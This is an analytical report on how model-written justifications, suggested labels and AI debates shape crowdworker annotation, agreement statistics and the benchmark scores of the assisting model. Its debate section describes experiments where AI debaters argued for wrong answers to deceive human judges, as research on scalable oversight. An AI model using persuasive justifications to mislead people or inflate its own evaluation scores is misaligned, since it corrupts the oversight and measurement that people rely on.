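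Showing both arguments together moved Social IQa ratings toward the middle of the scale, lowering the ratings of correct answers and slightly raising those of wrong ones. Palta and colleagues argued that this was not just a general drift, because opposing arguments pushed the already low ratings of wrong answers even lower. That is good evidence that raters responded to what the arguments said, but it doesn't rule out some general drift as well, which could happen if people become more cautious when they have more to read.

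### Regression to the mean

Palta and colleagues also report a "strong anchoring effect", based on what they call a causal analysis. This is an ordinary least-squares regression that uses an answer's starting rating and the type of argument shown to predict how much the rating changed. For human raters, the coefficient on the starting rating was between −0.46 and −0.55, so an answer that started one point higher than another ended only about half a point higher.

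The later raters never saw the starting ratings, which came from the 2024 study, so this isn't anchoring in the usual sense. Strong anchoring would also produce the opposite pattern, because if raters stuck firmly to a first rating, ratings would hardly change and the coefficient would be close to zero.

Chance alone can produce a negative coefficient. Suppose that the arguments had no effect at all. Let *T* be the average an answer would get from a very large number of raters, and *e* the chance error in the average of the first five. If those five happen to be generous, the answer starts too high, and the next five will probably bring it down. If they happen to be harsh, the next five will probably bring it up. This is regression to the mean, and it gives a coefficient of

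−var(*e*) / (var(*T*) + var(*e*)),

where var is the variance. The noisier the starting ratings, the more negative the coefficient.

Figures in the 2024 study allow a rough estimate of the coefficient that noise alone would produce. Average ratings of correct Social IQa answers had a standard deviation of 0.73, or a variance of about 0.53. If individual raters of the same answer typically differ with a standard deviation of one point, the average of five ratings has an error variance of 1/5 = 0.20. Noise alone would then give a coefficient of −0.20/0.53, or about −0.38, compared with the reported −0.46. A spread of one point is realistic, since the five ratings for "relieved", in the example about Ash retaking a test, were 5, 2, 5, 5 and 4.

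The same problem affects what the regression implies about the arguments. For correct Social IQa answers, the coefficient for a supporting argument is +0.24, even though their ratings fell by 0.26. The two figures are consistent because the coefficient describes an answer that started at 3, the middle of the scale, and the average correct answer started 1.10 points above that:

0.24 − 0.46 × 1.10 ≈ −0.26.

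If noise accounts for more than about half of the −0.46, correcting for it would make the +0.24 negative too. So we can't conclude from the regression that supporting arguments make correct answers more plausible. Describing the regression as causal doesn't solve this problem, because nobody assigned the starting ratings at random.

The gap between correct and wrong answers does not have this flaw, because the researchers sorted answers by benchmark label, which chance errors in the ratings could not affect. To study how the effect depends on the starting rating, they could have used one set of raters to sort answers into likely and unlikely, and a separate set to measure the change.

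### Both sides of a factual claim

Questions of everyday plausibility are a hard case for giving a justification for every answer option, because the arguments contain nothing to check. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on factual claims, half of them true, from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of claims written to fool other people. Eighty crowdworkers on Prolific, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims.

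One group saw only the claims. A second group also saw a one-sided explanation, a paragraph in which GPT-3.5 gave its verdict on the claim and explained it. These verdicts were right for 78% of the claims. A third group saw what the researchers call a contrastive explanation, which was two paragraphs side by side, one explaining why the claim was true and the other why it was false. GPT-3.5 wrote both kinds of explanation from ten retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs, which the second and third groups could not see. The remaining groups saw the Wikipedia paragraphs, either alone or with the one-sided explanation.

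| What workers saw besides the claim | Accuracy where the one-sided explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| The one-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs and the one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

The results match the simple model. Compared with the one-sided explanation, showing both sides lowered accuracy by 14 points where GPT-3.5 was right and raised it by 21 where GPT-3.5 was wrong. By the break-even formula, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if GPT-3.5 is right on fewer than 21/35 = 60% of claims, and it was right on more than that.

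However, overall accuracy doesn't show how many wrong labels repeat the model's mistakes, which matters most to a benchmark builder. At these rates, 1,000 claims would get roughly 244 wrong labels with the one-sided explanation, 143 of them repeating the model's mistakes. Showing both sides would give about 308 wrong labels, but only 97 would repeat the model's mistakes. This reduced the bias toward the model but made the labels less accurate overall. Workers who saw both sides still did better in both columns than workers who saw only the claim.

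The two sides were often unequal in practice. Si and colleagues analysed the reasons workers gave for their decisions and found that workers compared the strength of the two explanations in 41.8% of cases. In 26.9% of cases, both explanations supported the same answer, and workers accepted it for that reason. GPT-3.5 sometimes stated that a claim was true when the prompt had asked why it was false. For a false claim about the only verified original sled from *Citizen Kane*, it wrote even in the supporting explanation that there was more than one sled.

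Part of the benefit may therefore have come from GPT-3.5's failure to argue for the side it was given. Current models are much better at following such an instruction, so workers would get this clue less often. They would more often see two conflicting explanations, as they did for the claim that Joe Torre ranks third for wins among baseball managers. One explanation repeated that Torre was third, the other correctly put him fifth, and workers had no source to check them against. Workers were about as accurate with Wikipedia paragraphs as with the two explanations, but reading the paragraphs took them 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the one-sided explanation.

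*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar benefit when people see arguments both for and against an AI's answer. When the answer was wrong, the odds that people accepted it were 1.7 times as high if they saw only supporting arguments. Overall accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher with both kinds of argument, but that difference could easily be due to chance. People still rated the supporting-only version as more helpful, so a builder who chose a format based on workers' preferences would probably choose the more misleading one.

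### Debates with human judges

AI safety researchers have studied balanced arguments under the name of debate. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a human decides which is right. They hoped this would let people supervise systems that know more than they do. Debate would reward honesty if false claims are easier to expose than to defend. This condition is a version of the hidden premise. Unlike separate justifications for each option, a debate usually also lets each side respond to the other.

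An early study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), found that showing judges arguments along with excerpts from the text did not help them more than showing the excerpts alone. For questions about long stories, freelance writers wrote one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer, each with up to three excerpts from the story. The 194 judges, from Mechanical Turk, had 90 seconds to choose, with the whole story open on the page. On about half of the questions, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts added, and 71.7% with both excerpts and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

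The payment scheme may have skewed the results. Writers earned 50 cents when a judge chose a wrong answer they had argued for, but 10 cents when the answer was correct, because arguing for a wrong answer is harder. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the judges who responded said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

Rebuttals did not help either. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired professional writers to answer each argument with a counter-argument. They gave 16 selected judges, who could also abstain, up to five minutes per judgment. Judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with excerpts alone, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% with counter-arguments as well. These differences were not significant. Two people who rated a sample of the arguments for quality scored those for the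 correct answer higher. Better arguments for the correct answer may therefore be necessary for balance to work, but they were not sufficient in this study.

In later experiments, only the debaters could read the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotes that software had verified as genuine. The 19 participants, mostly student debaters, took turns as debaters and judges, and GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in some rounds. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a similar design in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater and 21 judges they had trained and screened.

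Two more studies recruited judges through Prolific and recorded their answers before and after an AI debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. GPT-4o argued both sides and could cite scientific sources. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, without a source text to quote from.

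All four compared debate with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for a single answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Experiment | Who argued | What judges could check | Accuracy with one side | Accuracy with both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Verified quotes | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Verified quotes | 80% | 78% |
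| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Verified quotes | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Citations to sources | 60.0% (61.4% before) | 70.1% (63.2% before) |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | No source text | 48.8% (51.3% before) | 57.6% (41.3% before) |

In Khan and colleagues' study, people with no help were right 60% of the time, so both forms of advice helped considerably. But those people couldn't read the story they were answering questions about. A crowdworker who labels a reading-comprehension item normally has the passage, as Parrish and colleagues' judges did.

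### What the one-sided comparison leaves out

An adviser that is wrong half of the time is useful for testing whether people can resist deception, but it poorly represents a model whose justifications a benchmark builder would consider showing. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a real model may be right more often than their consultants were.

Rahman and colleagues' results make it possible to separate the two cases. When the adviser argued for the truth, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84%. When it argued for a falsehood, accuracy fell from 61% to 37%. Debate ended at 70.1%. A one-sided adviser that was right on a share *m* of the claims would beat it if

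*m* × 83.9 + (1 − *m*) × 37.4 > 70.1,

which means an *m* above about 70%. This assumes that people would respond to a more accurate adviser in the same way. As with Si and colleagues' claims, balance protects people best from a model that is often wrong, and with an accurate model it costs correct labels. The labels it saves are the ones on which the model would otherwise have misled workers.

Khan and colleagues' debates supported the premise that the truth has better arguments, at least when language models were the judges. Debaters won more often when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage grew as the researchers made them more persuasive. When judges heard from a single adviser instead, more persuasive advisers made the judges less accurate. These results are the best evidence that justifying every answer option could work better as models improve.

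This result, however, comes from favourable conditions that everyday-knowledge questions don't offer. The researchers used only questions that every reader with enough time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. The debaters had the story in front of them, and software marked any quote that was not genuine.

The result depends on how skilled the debaters are. When GPT-4 was the only adviser, Michael and colleagues' judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for a wrong answer and 74% if it argued for the right one, because it lied so badly that it gave the answer away. Skilled people who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judges 40% of the time. Newer models are probably closer to the skilled people, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for wrong answers more successfully than paid humans in the quiz experiment.

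Carro and colleagues' experiment most closely resembles a labelling page where workers can only weigh one argument against another. The debate group's improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant and suggests that debate can help even without a text to quote. But the researchers deliberately recruited about half of the judges from people with a false general belief about the topic, and the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The final scores were 57.6% for the debate group and 48.8% for the consultancy group. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, respectively, and by a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time.

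Combining several judges by majority vote raised the accuracy after debate to 62.5%, from 43.1% before. This result is encouraging for benchmarks labelled by majority vote, but the researchers obtained it by regrouping answers they had already collected.

Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Elasky and colleagues, in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model can hardly meet that condition on an everyday-knowledge benchmark, because ordinary people supply the standard of correctness.

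### From two options to five

Every debate in these experiments had two sides, but a CommonsenseQA item has five options. GPT-4o's argument for "bedroom" is 48 words long. At four words a second, workers would need a minute to read five arguments of that length, and two minutes to read arguments for and against every option. At Prolific pay of $15 an hour, each extra minute costs 25 cents, or $1,250 for 1,000 questions with five workers each. Workers paid a fixed amount per question would also have a strong reason to skip some of the arguments.

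A worker who reads only two of the five arguments no longer has balanced information, and which two they read may depend on the page layout. Debate researchers reduce this problem by swapping the order of the arguments. The length of an argument can also bias the worker's choice. In Parrish and colleagues' single-turn experiment, judges became about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an option for every ten extra words in its argument. A benchmark builder can require the same word count for every option, but then the model has to pad weak arguments to look as substantial as strong ones.

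A builder could instead ask the model to assess each option honestly. ChatGPT-5's explanations for the LSAT questions, which helped students a lot, were closer to this because they discussed every answer choice without having to argue for it. But honest assessments show which answer the model rates highest, so workers can follow it. Making the model defend every option hides its preference but makes the wrong answers look better than the model rates them.

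## What assisted labels do to annotator agreement and to model scores

Most benchmark builders have no reference labels for most of their items, so they judge label quality by how often annotators agree. They then use the labels to score models. Model assistance can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate, and it can raise the score of the model that supplied the assistance.

### Cohen's kappa

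The usual measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance. Let *p*ₒ be the share of items to which both give the same label. Let *p*ₑ be the share on which they would match if each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. Then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Two annotators who each answer "yes" to half of the items would match on 50% of them by chance. If they actually match on 80%, kappa is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6.

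The formula for kappa does not involve the correct answer. Suppose two workers answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right 70% of the time. They match when both are right (49% of questions) or both are wrong (9%), so they match on 58%. If "yes" is correct for half of the questions, they would match on 50% by chance, and kappa is (0.58 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.16. If both workers instead copy a model that is also right 70% of the time, kappa rises to 1 but accuracy stays at 70%.

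Agreement is normally good evidence because independent annotators have little reason to match unless they noticed the same thing in the item. A shared model answer gives them another reason. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, warn of "spurious agreement" when annotators correct the same automatic draft. They cite a 1993 experiment in which people tagging parts of speech agreed on 92.8% of words when they started from scratch and on 96.5% when they corrected a program's tags. The draft may have prevented slips, or different people may have left the same mistakes in place, and the two percentages are consistent with either explanation.

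High agreement can also come from a checker who rarely objects. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, compared people with language models as checkers of a grammar benchmark. The models replaced human checkers, and nobody saw their output. Each item in the English set has two sentences, one of which is labeled acceptable. In 19 of the 348 pairs, the label is doubtful because at most half of the human judges chose that sentence. When asked to pick the better sentence, the models matched the majority of the other judges on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, and a panel of five people matched on 93.4%. Yet the models caught only 9% to 20% of the doubtful labels, while a single person caught 47%. Approving every label would have produced almost 95% agreement, since most of the labels were fine.

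### When all five voters read the same text

A majority vote depends even more on independence. If five workers are each right with probability *a*, the probability that at least three are right is

10*a*³(1 − *a*)² + 5*a*⁴(1 − *a*) + *a*⁵.

For *a* = 0.7, this is about 84%, compared with 70% for any one worker. If all five read the same misleading text and it lowers each worker's accuracy to 40%, the vote's accuracy falls to about 32%. The vote is then less accurate than a single worker, because it amplifies whatever most workers tend to do. If only one of the five had read the text, the vote would still be right about 76% of the time.

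A good justification has the opposite effect, so the overall result depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 two-option questions correctly, and its justifications raise each worker's accuracy from 70% to 90% on those questions but lower it from 70% to 40% on the other 200.

| | No assistance | All five workers see the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 70% | 80% |
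| Accuracy of the majority vote | 84% | 86% |
| Wrong labels | 163 | 143 |
| Wrong labels that match the model's answer | 33 | 137 |
| Model's measured score (true score 80%) | 70% | 93% |

Model-written justifications make both individual workers and their combined votes more accurate, and would raise agreement between pairs of workers from 58% to 76%. But nearly all of the remaining errors favour the model, so the assisted labels overstate its ability, whereas the unassisted labels understate it. A builder who looked only at accuracy would approve of the justifications without noticing this bias.

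### A large rise in kappa from very few revisions

Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026), in *ReasonScaffold*, tested whether showing annotators a model's reasoning, but not its answer, raises their agreement. For each task, four people with annotation experience labelled 500 conversational utterances, either for sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) or for whether the speaker expresses an opinion. They first labelled without the model's help. On a second pass, they saw examples that a language model had made up for each category, along with its step-by-step analysis of the utterance. They were told to revise a label only if the analysis pointed out something they had missed or clarified a borderline case.

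| Task | Kappa before | Kappa after | Labels revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.74% |
| Opinion | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.05% |

Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava conclude that the reasoning settled a few ambiguous cases without changing people's judgments more widely. But kappa could rise so much from so few revisions only if nearly all the utterances had the same label.

To see why, take two annotators who each revise 0.74% of their labels. Each revision can turn at most one disagreement into a match, so the share of items on which they match rises by at most 2 × 0.74 = 1.48 percentage points. If chance agreement hardly moved, the rise in kappa is the rise in *p*ₒ divided by 1 − *p*ₑ. A rise of 0.22 therefore requires

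1 − *p*ₑ ≤ 0.0148 / 0.22 ≈ 0.067,

which means chance agreement of about 0.93 or more. (Revising so few labels could not move chance agreement enough to change this result.) The same calculation for the opinion task gives at least 0.82.

Chance agreement of 0.93 would mean that about 97% of the utterances had the same sentiment label, presumably "neutral". The two annotators would have disagreed on about eight of the 500 utterances at first and about one afterwards, so the apparently dramatic improvement in consistency would reflect a change in only about seven utterances.

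The paper reports no label distribution and no count of disputed utterances, so readers cannot check this from the published figures. If the labels were fairly balanced, with chance agreement of 0.4, annotators would have had to revise at least 6.6% of them, nine times the reported rate. That rate is also questionable because it does not correspond to a whole number of revisions out of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 labels, and because the paper refers to four annotators in some places and two in others.

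The researchers acknowledge that the study also did not measure accuracy. They argue that anchoring is unlikely because people revised labels in both directions, for example from negative to positive and the reverse. But a model also calls some utterances positive and others negative, so annotators who followed it would revise in both directions too. Comparing the revised labels with the model's withheld answers would be a better test. The researchers had those answers, since they compared the model's probabilities with the human consensus. The study also had no comparison in which annotators made a second pass without the reasoning.

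### Suggested labels and the suggesting model's score

The clearest evidence on scores comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, the experiment with suggested labels but no justifications. Its 410 crowdworkers read excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts from New York about the pandemic and vaccination, and 20 possible labels, such as "family and friends" as an influence on health decisions. An excerpt could have any number of labels. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

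One group of annotators worked without suggestions. Three groups saw GPT-4's labels, one as a line of text, one as a line of text that disclosed the AI source, and one already highlighted in the answer form. Another group saw text suggestions from the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B. For each excerpt, the researchers measured overlap as the share of a model's labels that the annotators also chose.

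| What annotators saw | Overlap with at least 3 of 5 annotators | Overlap with all 5 | Average time per excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions (overlap with GPT-4's labels) | 40% | 8% | 54 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels, in three formats | 81–87% | 28–38% | 66–79 seconds |
| Llama's labels (overlap with Llama's labels) | 65% | 30% | 91 seconds |

The suggestions doubled annotators' overlap with GPT-4, and the highlighted version produced the most unanimous votes. A benchmark builder who saw only the assisted labels would conclude that people strongly endorsed GPT-4's choices, even though people who hadn't seen those choices mostly did not make them.

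The researchers then treated the majority labels as the answer key and scored the models with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's labels that are in the key) and recall (the share of the key's labels that the model found). F1 ranges from 0 to 1. Each model's answers stayed the same, but its score depended on the key. Averaged over the 20 labels, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted key and 0.79 against the key made with its text suggestions. Llama went from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

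Some of the rise could be real improvement, since an unassisted worker choosing among 20 labels can easily overlook one that fits, and a suggestion may remind them of it. This may have happened with the label for people who based their decisions on data, which unassisted annotators applied to four excerpts and those who saw GPT-4's text suggestions applied to 19. A researcher studying vaccine decisions would conclude from the first set of labels that this motive was rare and from the second that it was fairly common. The study had no reference labels to settle which is right. It had only simple comprehension checks, which people failed about equally often with and without suggestions. But those checks used excerpts on which nearly everyone agrees, and suggestions probably matter most on excerpts where people disagree.

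Suggestions saved no time, but the comparison was not quite fair. Annotators who saw suggestions also had to rate their helpfulness and accuracy after each excerpt, which ordinary labelling would not require, and this took up some of the additional 12 to 25 seconds with GPT-4. The rating may also have affected the labels, because it made annotators consider the suggestions on every excerpt. That could have made them either more critical of the suggestions or more likely to use them.

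### When higher agreement may reflect corrections

The best case for treating agreement as a sign of correction comes from TREC, a series of evaluations of search technology run by the US standards institute NIST. In 2024, one part of TREC tested systems that answer questions and cite web passages. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports how judges decided whether a cited passage supported a sentence fully, partly or not at all. The judges were people NIST had trained for the task, not crowdworkers. They worked from scratch on 22 topics and saw GPT-4o's label, without any explanation, on 14 others.

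Judges gave exactly the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time when they labelled from scratch and 72% of the time when they saw its label. Kappa between judge and model rises from about 0.33 to 0.57, calculated from the paper's breakdown of the labels, so chance agreement does not explain the increase. The topics differed between the two conditions, which may explain part of it.

To find out whether the judge or the model was right when they disagreed, the researchers had another person judge a sample of 537 disagreements from scratch.

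| Original condition | New judge matched GPT-4o | New judge matched the first judge | New judge matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| With GPT-4o's label shown | 52% | 37% | 11% |

The new judge thus sided with GPT-4o more often than with the trained judge. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), a longer version of the paper, gives examples of what the first judges missed. One answer said Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gives both ages, but the judge marked it as no support. Mistakes like this are easy to make with long passages, and a judge who had seen GPT-4o's label might have looked again and found the ages. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same thing.

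These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the labels improved, if we assume that the new judge is always right, that the sample represents all disagreements, and that a label is right whenever the first judge and GPT-4o agree. The first judges' accuracy would then rise substantially, from 56 + 0.31 × 44 ≈ 70% when they labeled from scratch to 72 + 0.37 × 28 ≈ 82% when they saw GPT-4o's label.

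The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about agreements, because nobody re-judged the items on which the first judge and GPT-4o agreed. If a judge accepted a wrong label from GPT-4o, the item counted as an agreement and could not enter the re-judged sample. GPT-4o's own accuracy suggests that this may have happened. The same arithmetic puts it at about 78% on the topics judged from scratch and 87% on the topics where judges saw its labels. GPT-4o produced its labels without any influence from the judges, so showing judges the labels cannot have made the labels more accurate. Either the second set of topics was easier for GPT-4o, or some of the agreements were mistakes that judges had accepted.

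There was also only one new judge, who may have been more lenient. That judge marked half of the disputed items as full support, whereas the first judges had marked 47% of them as no support. Some of the apparent errors may therefore reflect different standards for support. Still, the re-judging is good evidence that when people disagree with a model, it is often the people who are wrong.

### How a model's failures disappear from its score

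If a model's justification persuades a worker to accept a correct answer, the answer is still scored correctly. Persuasion therefore distorts scores mainly on the items the model gets wrong, which are the ones a benchmark is meant to find.

Suppose that a model truly answers 900 of 1,000 items correctly, and that 40 of its 100 errors become the benchmark label. All the other labels are right. The model then scores 940, and its measured error rate falls from 10% to 6%. Only 4% of the labels are wrong, which many builders would find acceptable, but those labels hide 40% of the model's failures. More generally, if a share *q* of the model's errors enter the key, the measured error rate is

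true error rate × (1 − *q*).

The distortion is even larger when researchers use the benchmark to measure progress. Suppose a later model answers all 1,000 items correctly. It scores 96%, because the 40 wrong labels count against it. The measured difference between the two models is then only 2 percentage points, although the true difference is 10.

Labels made by correcting a system's drafts could plausibly hide 40% of that system's errors. Berzak and colleagues had five trained students correct draft labels for 360 sentences. Some drafts came from parsers, programs that work out a sentence's grammatical structure, and none included justifications. One parser, Turbo, had 39% fewer measured errors against labels made by correcting its own drafts than against labels made by correcting a person's. For another, RBG, the reduction was 32%. Simple inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation,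 because the students had to delete a mark to approve a line unchanged, a step meant to prevent passive approval. Other students then compared the resulting labels without knowing where they came from. Where the labels differed, these students preferred those based on a person's draft 57% to 64% of the time, so the higher scores did not come from better labels.

Model failures can also disappear from a benchmark when its builder deletes the items that models get wrong. When Tang and Qu used a language model to filter their benchmarks, it flagged many pairs whose labels people supported. Ten other language models were on average 18.9 percentage points less accurate on those pairs than on pairs that both people and the filter accepted. Removing everything the filter flagged raised the models' scores by 5.6 points more than removing the same number of pairs at random. Something similar could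 happen when annotators are allowed to discard faulty items, if a model's justification for its wrong answer convinces them that a sound question is ambiguous.

### Whether rival models gain too

If assisted labels raised every model's score equally, the scores would be a poor measure of ability but could still be used to rank models. Berzak and colleagues tested whether the increase was equal by scoring both parsers against all three sets of labels. Each score is the percentage of words that a parser linked to the right other word with the right grammatical relation.

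| Labels made by correcting | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's draft | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Turbo's draft | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| RBG's draft | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The rival parser gained too, but less than half as much. Two parsers that were practically tied ended up about four points apart, and whichever one had supplied the drafts that students corrected came first. The rival presumably gained because the parsers tend to give some of the same answers, so a draft from one makes annotators more likely to accept the answers they share. When a student approved an answer that both parsers had given, judges had little or no preference for the human-based alternative. Approving answers that only one parser gave did the most damage.

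Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

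Shared mistakes also limit the benefit of showing workers the majority answer of several models. On the Colombian questions, the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the correct answer was available but outvoted.

Whether a rival gains overall depends on how it does on the items where the assisting model's error became the label. Let *g* be the share of these that the rival answers correctly, and *c* the chance that it picks the same wrong option when it fails. It loses a point on each item it gets right and gains one on each shared mistake, so it comes out ahead only if

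(1 − *g*) × *c* > *g*, or *g* < *c* / (1 + *c*).

With *c* = 0.6, the rival's score rises if it is right on fewer than 37.5% of these items. In the earlier example with 40 wrong labels, a rival whose true score is also 900 and that is right on half of the 40 items loses 20 points, gains 12, and ends at 892. The model that helped the annotators scores 940. A weaker rival that is right on a fifth of the 40 would gain a net of about 11 points.

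Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers as the answer key, with no human annotators. The key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied it, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Labels from people who sometimes follow a model should distort scores in the same way, but less.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* suggests that labels made with one model's suggestions would also raise rival models' scores on subjective tasks. Llama scored 0.44 against labels that annotators made without assistance but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, so the two models resembled each other more than either resembled the annotators. (An appendix table lists F1 scores that average only 0.44 for the comparison with GPT-4's labels, but the precision and recall beside them give 0.62.) Labels that move toward GPT-4's should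 therefore usually raise Llama's score too. The researchers did not measure the size of this gain by scoring either model against labels made with the other's suggestions.

Rankings can stay nearly the same despite some influence on the labels. In Tang and Qu's study, at most two of the 45 pairs of models changed places after filtering. A companion TREC study by Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, covered 77 entries from search systems. NIST judges graded how relevant passages were to a query, and on some topics they first saw GPT-4o's grades without reasons. The researchers ranked the entries on each topic by the judges' grades and by GPT-4o's, then measured how similar the two rankings were (1 means identical). The average similarity was 0.55 when judges worked without model output, 0.62 when GPT-4o only removed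 passages it considered irrelevant, and 0.72 when judges saw its grades. These comparisons are rough because the topics differed between conditions.

Averaged over all topics, however, the entries ranked nearly the same whichever procedure was used. Rankings based on assisted grades were no closer to those from unassisted judges than rankings based on GPT-4o's grades alone, so the human work brought no visible benefit.

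This is only partly reassuring for benchmarks of language models. The TREC entries were search systems, and GPT-4o graded them but did not compete. In the parser experiment, the system that supplied the drafts was also being ranked, and both times it scored higher than an equally good rival. The same concern applies to a benchmark if the model that assists its annotators will also appear on its leaderboard. The benchmark may also be used for years, and stronger models that appear later will lose points for correctly answering questions that the assisting model got wrong.

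## How to test the effect when trusted answers exist

If questions have reference labels, an experiment can directly measure how justifications change workers' answers. Suppose a benchmark builder has several thousand four-choice questions about software commands and is deciding whether to show crowdworkers a model's justifications. One question asks which flag makes the Linux command *ls* list the most recently modified files first. The choices are -t, -S, -r and -a, and the correct answer, according to the manual, is -t.

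### What to estimate

The target quantity is the difference in accuracy between assisted and unassisted workers on the same items. The builder needs two versions of it:

Δ(right) = assisted accuracy − unassisted accuracy, on items the model gets right

Δ(wrong) = assisted accuracy − unassisted accuracy, on items the model gets wrong

Both groups label the same items, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the result. If the builder keeps the two estimates separate, they can use the accounting identity to combine them for a model of any accuracy. On the items the model gets wrong, the builder should also count how many labels match the model's answer, since only those favour the model.

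Sorting items into these two groups depends on the reference labels, and errors in those labels are concentrated in the group that matters most. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* used several language models to relabel 160 examples from each of four datasets. Two experts, who saw neither label, then judged the examples where the models disagreed with the published label. The reported rates imply that the published label was wrong in 28% to 62% of these disagreements, depending on the dataset.

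Errors in even a fairly accurate answer key can distort the results. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 5% of the reference labels are wrong, spread evenly. The model will then disagree with the key on its 100 real mistakes and on 45 questions it got right, so nearly a third of its apparent errors are errors in the key. If a good justification persuades a worker to accept the model's answer on one of those 45, the worker will be wrongly counted as misled. Experts should therefore recheck every item on which the model and the key disagree, without seeing either answer, along with a random sample of the rest to find mistakes they share.

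### Six arms

An arm is a group of workers who all see the same form of assistance. Each arm should differ from some other arm in only one respect, so that a difference in their results has one interpretation.

| Arm | Compare it with | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – |
| Answer only | Nothing | The effect of the model's answer |
| Answer with neutral text | Answer only | The effect of having more to read |
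| Answer with justification | Answer with neutral text | The effect of the argument |
| Justification only | Nothing | The effect of an argument whose conclusion the page withholds |
| Option-by-option justifications | Nothing | The effect of an argument for every option |

The neutral text should be as long as the justification but favour no option. For the *ls* question, it could explain that the command lists the contents of a directory and is one of the oldest in Unix. Without this arm, justifications might seem to help only because having more text on the page makes workers slow down and reread the question. Neutral text is hard to write because even a plain restatement of the question can help, as it may have helped the students who answered LSAT questions in a second language.

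Explanations need to be matched on other features as well as length. Danry and colleagues checked that their honest and deceptive explanations did not differ significantly in word count, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. The effect of length seems to vary between tasks. Longer arguments got more votes in the first debate experiment by Parrish and colleagues, but Palta and colleagues found that the length of GPT-4o's arguments was almost unrelated to how far people's plausibility ratings moved.

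Workers who see a justification for each option get several texts and no model answer, while workers who see a one-sided justification get one text and the model's answer. Because the two formats differ in both ways, comparing them can show which does better but not why. That is still useful to a builder who may have to choose between them. A builder with a small budget could drop the last two arms in the table and still learn whether showing a justification with the answer has any effect beyond showing the answer alone.

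### One arm per worker or a staged reveal

The simplest design randomly assigns each worker to one arm for the whole session, so workers see the page as they would in a real labelling project. Because different people work in each arm, the experiment needs enough workers for their differences to average out. Workers may also quit more often in the arms with more to read. If impatient workers abandon the option-by-option arm, those who stay will look unusually careful, so the builder should report how many workers left each arm.

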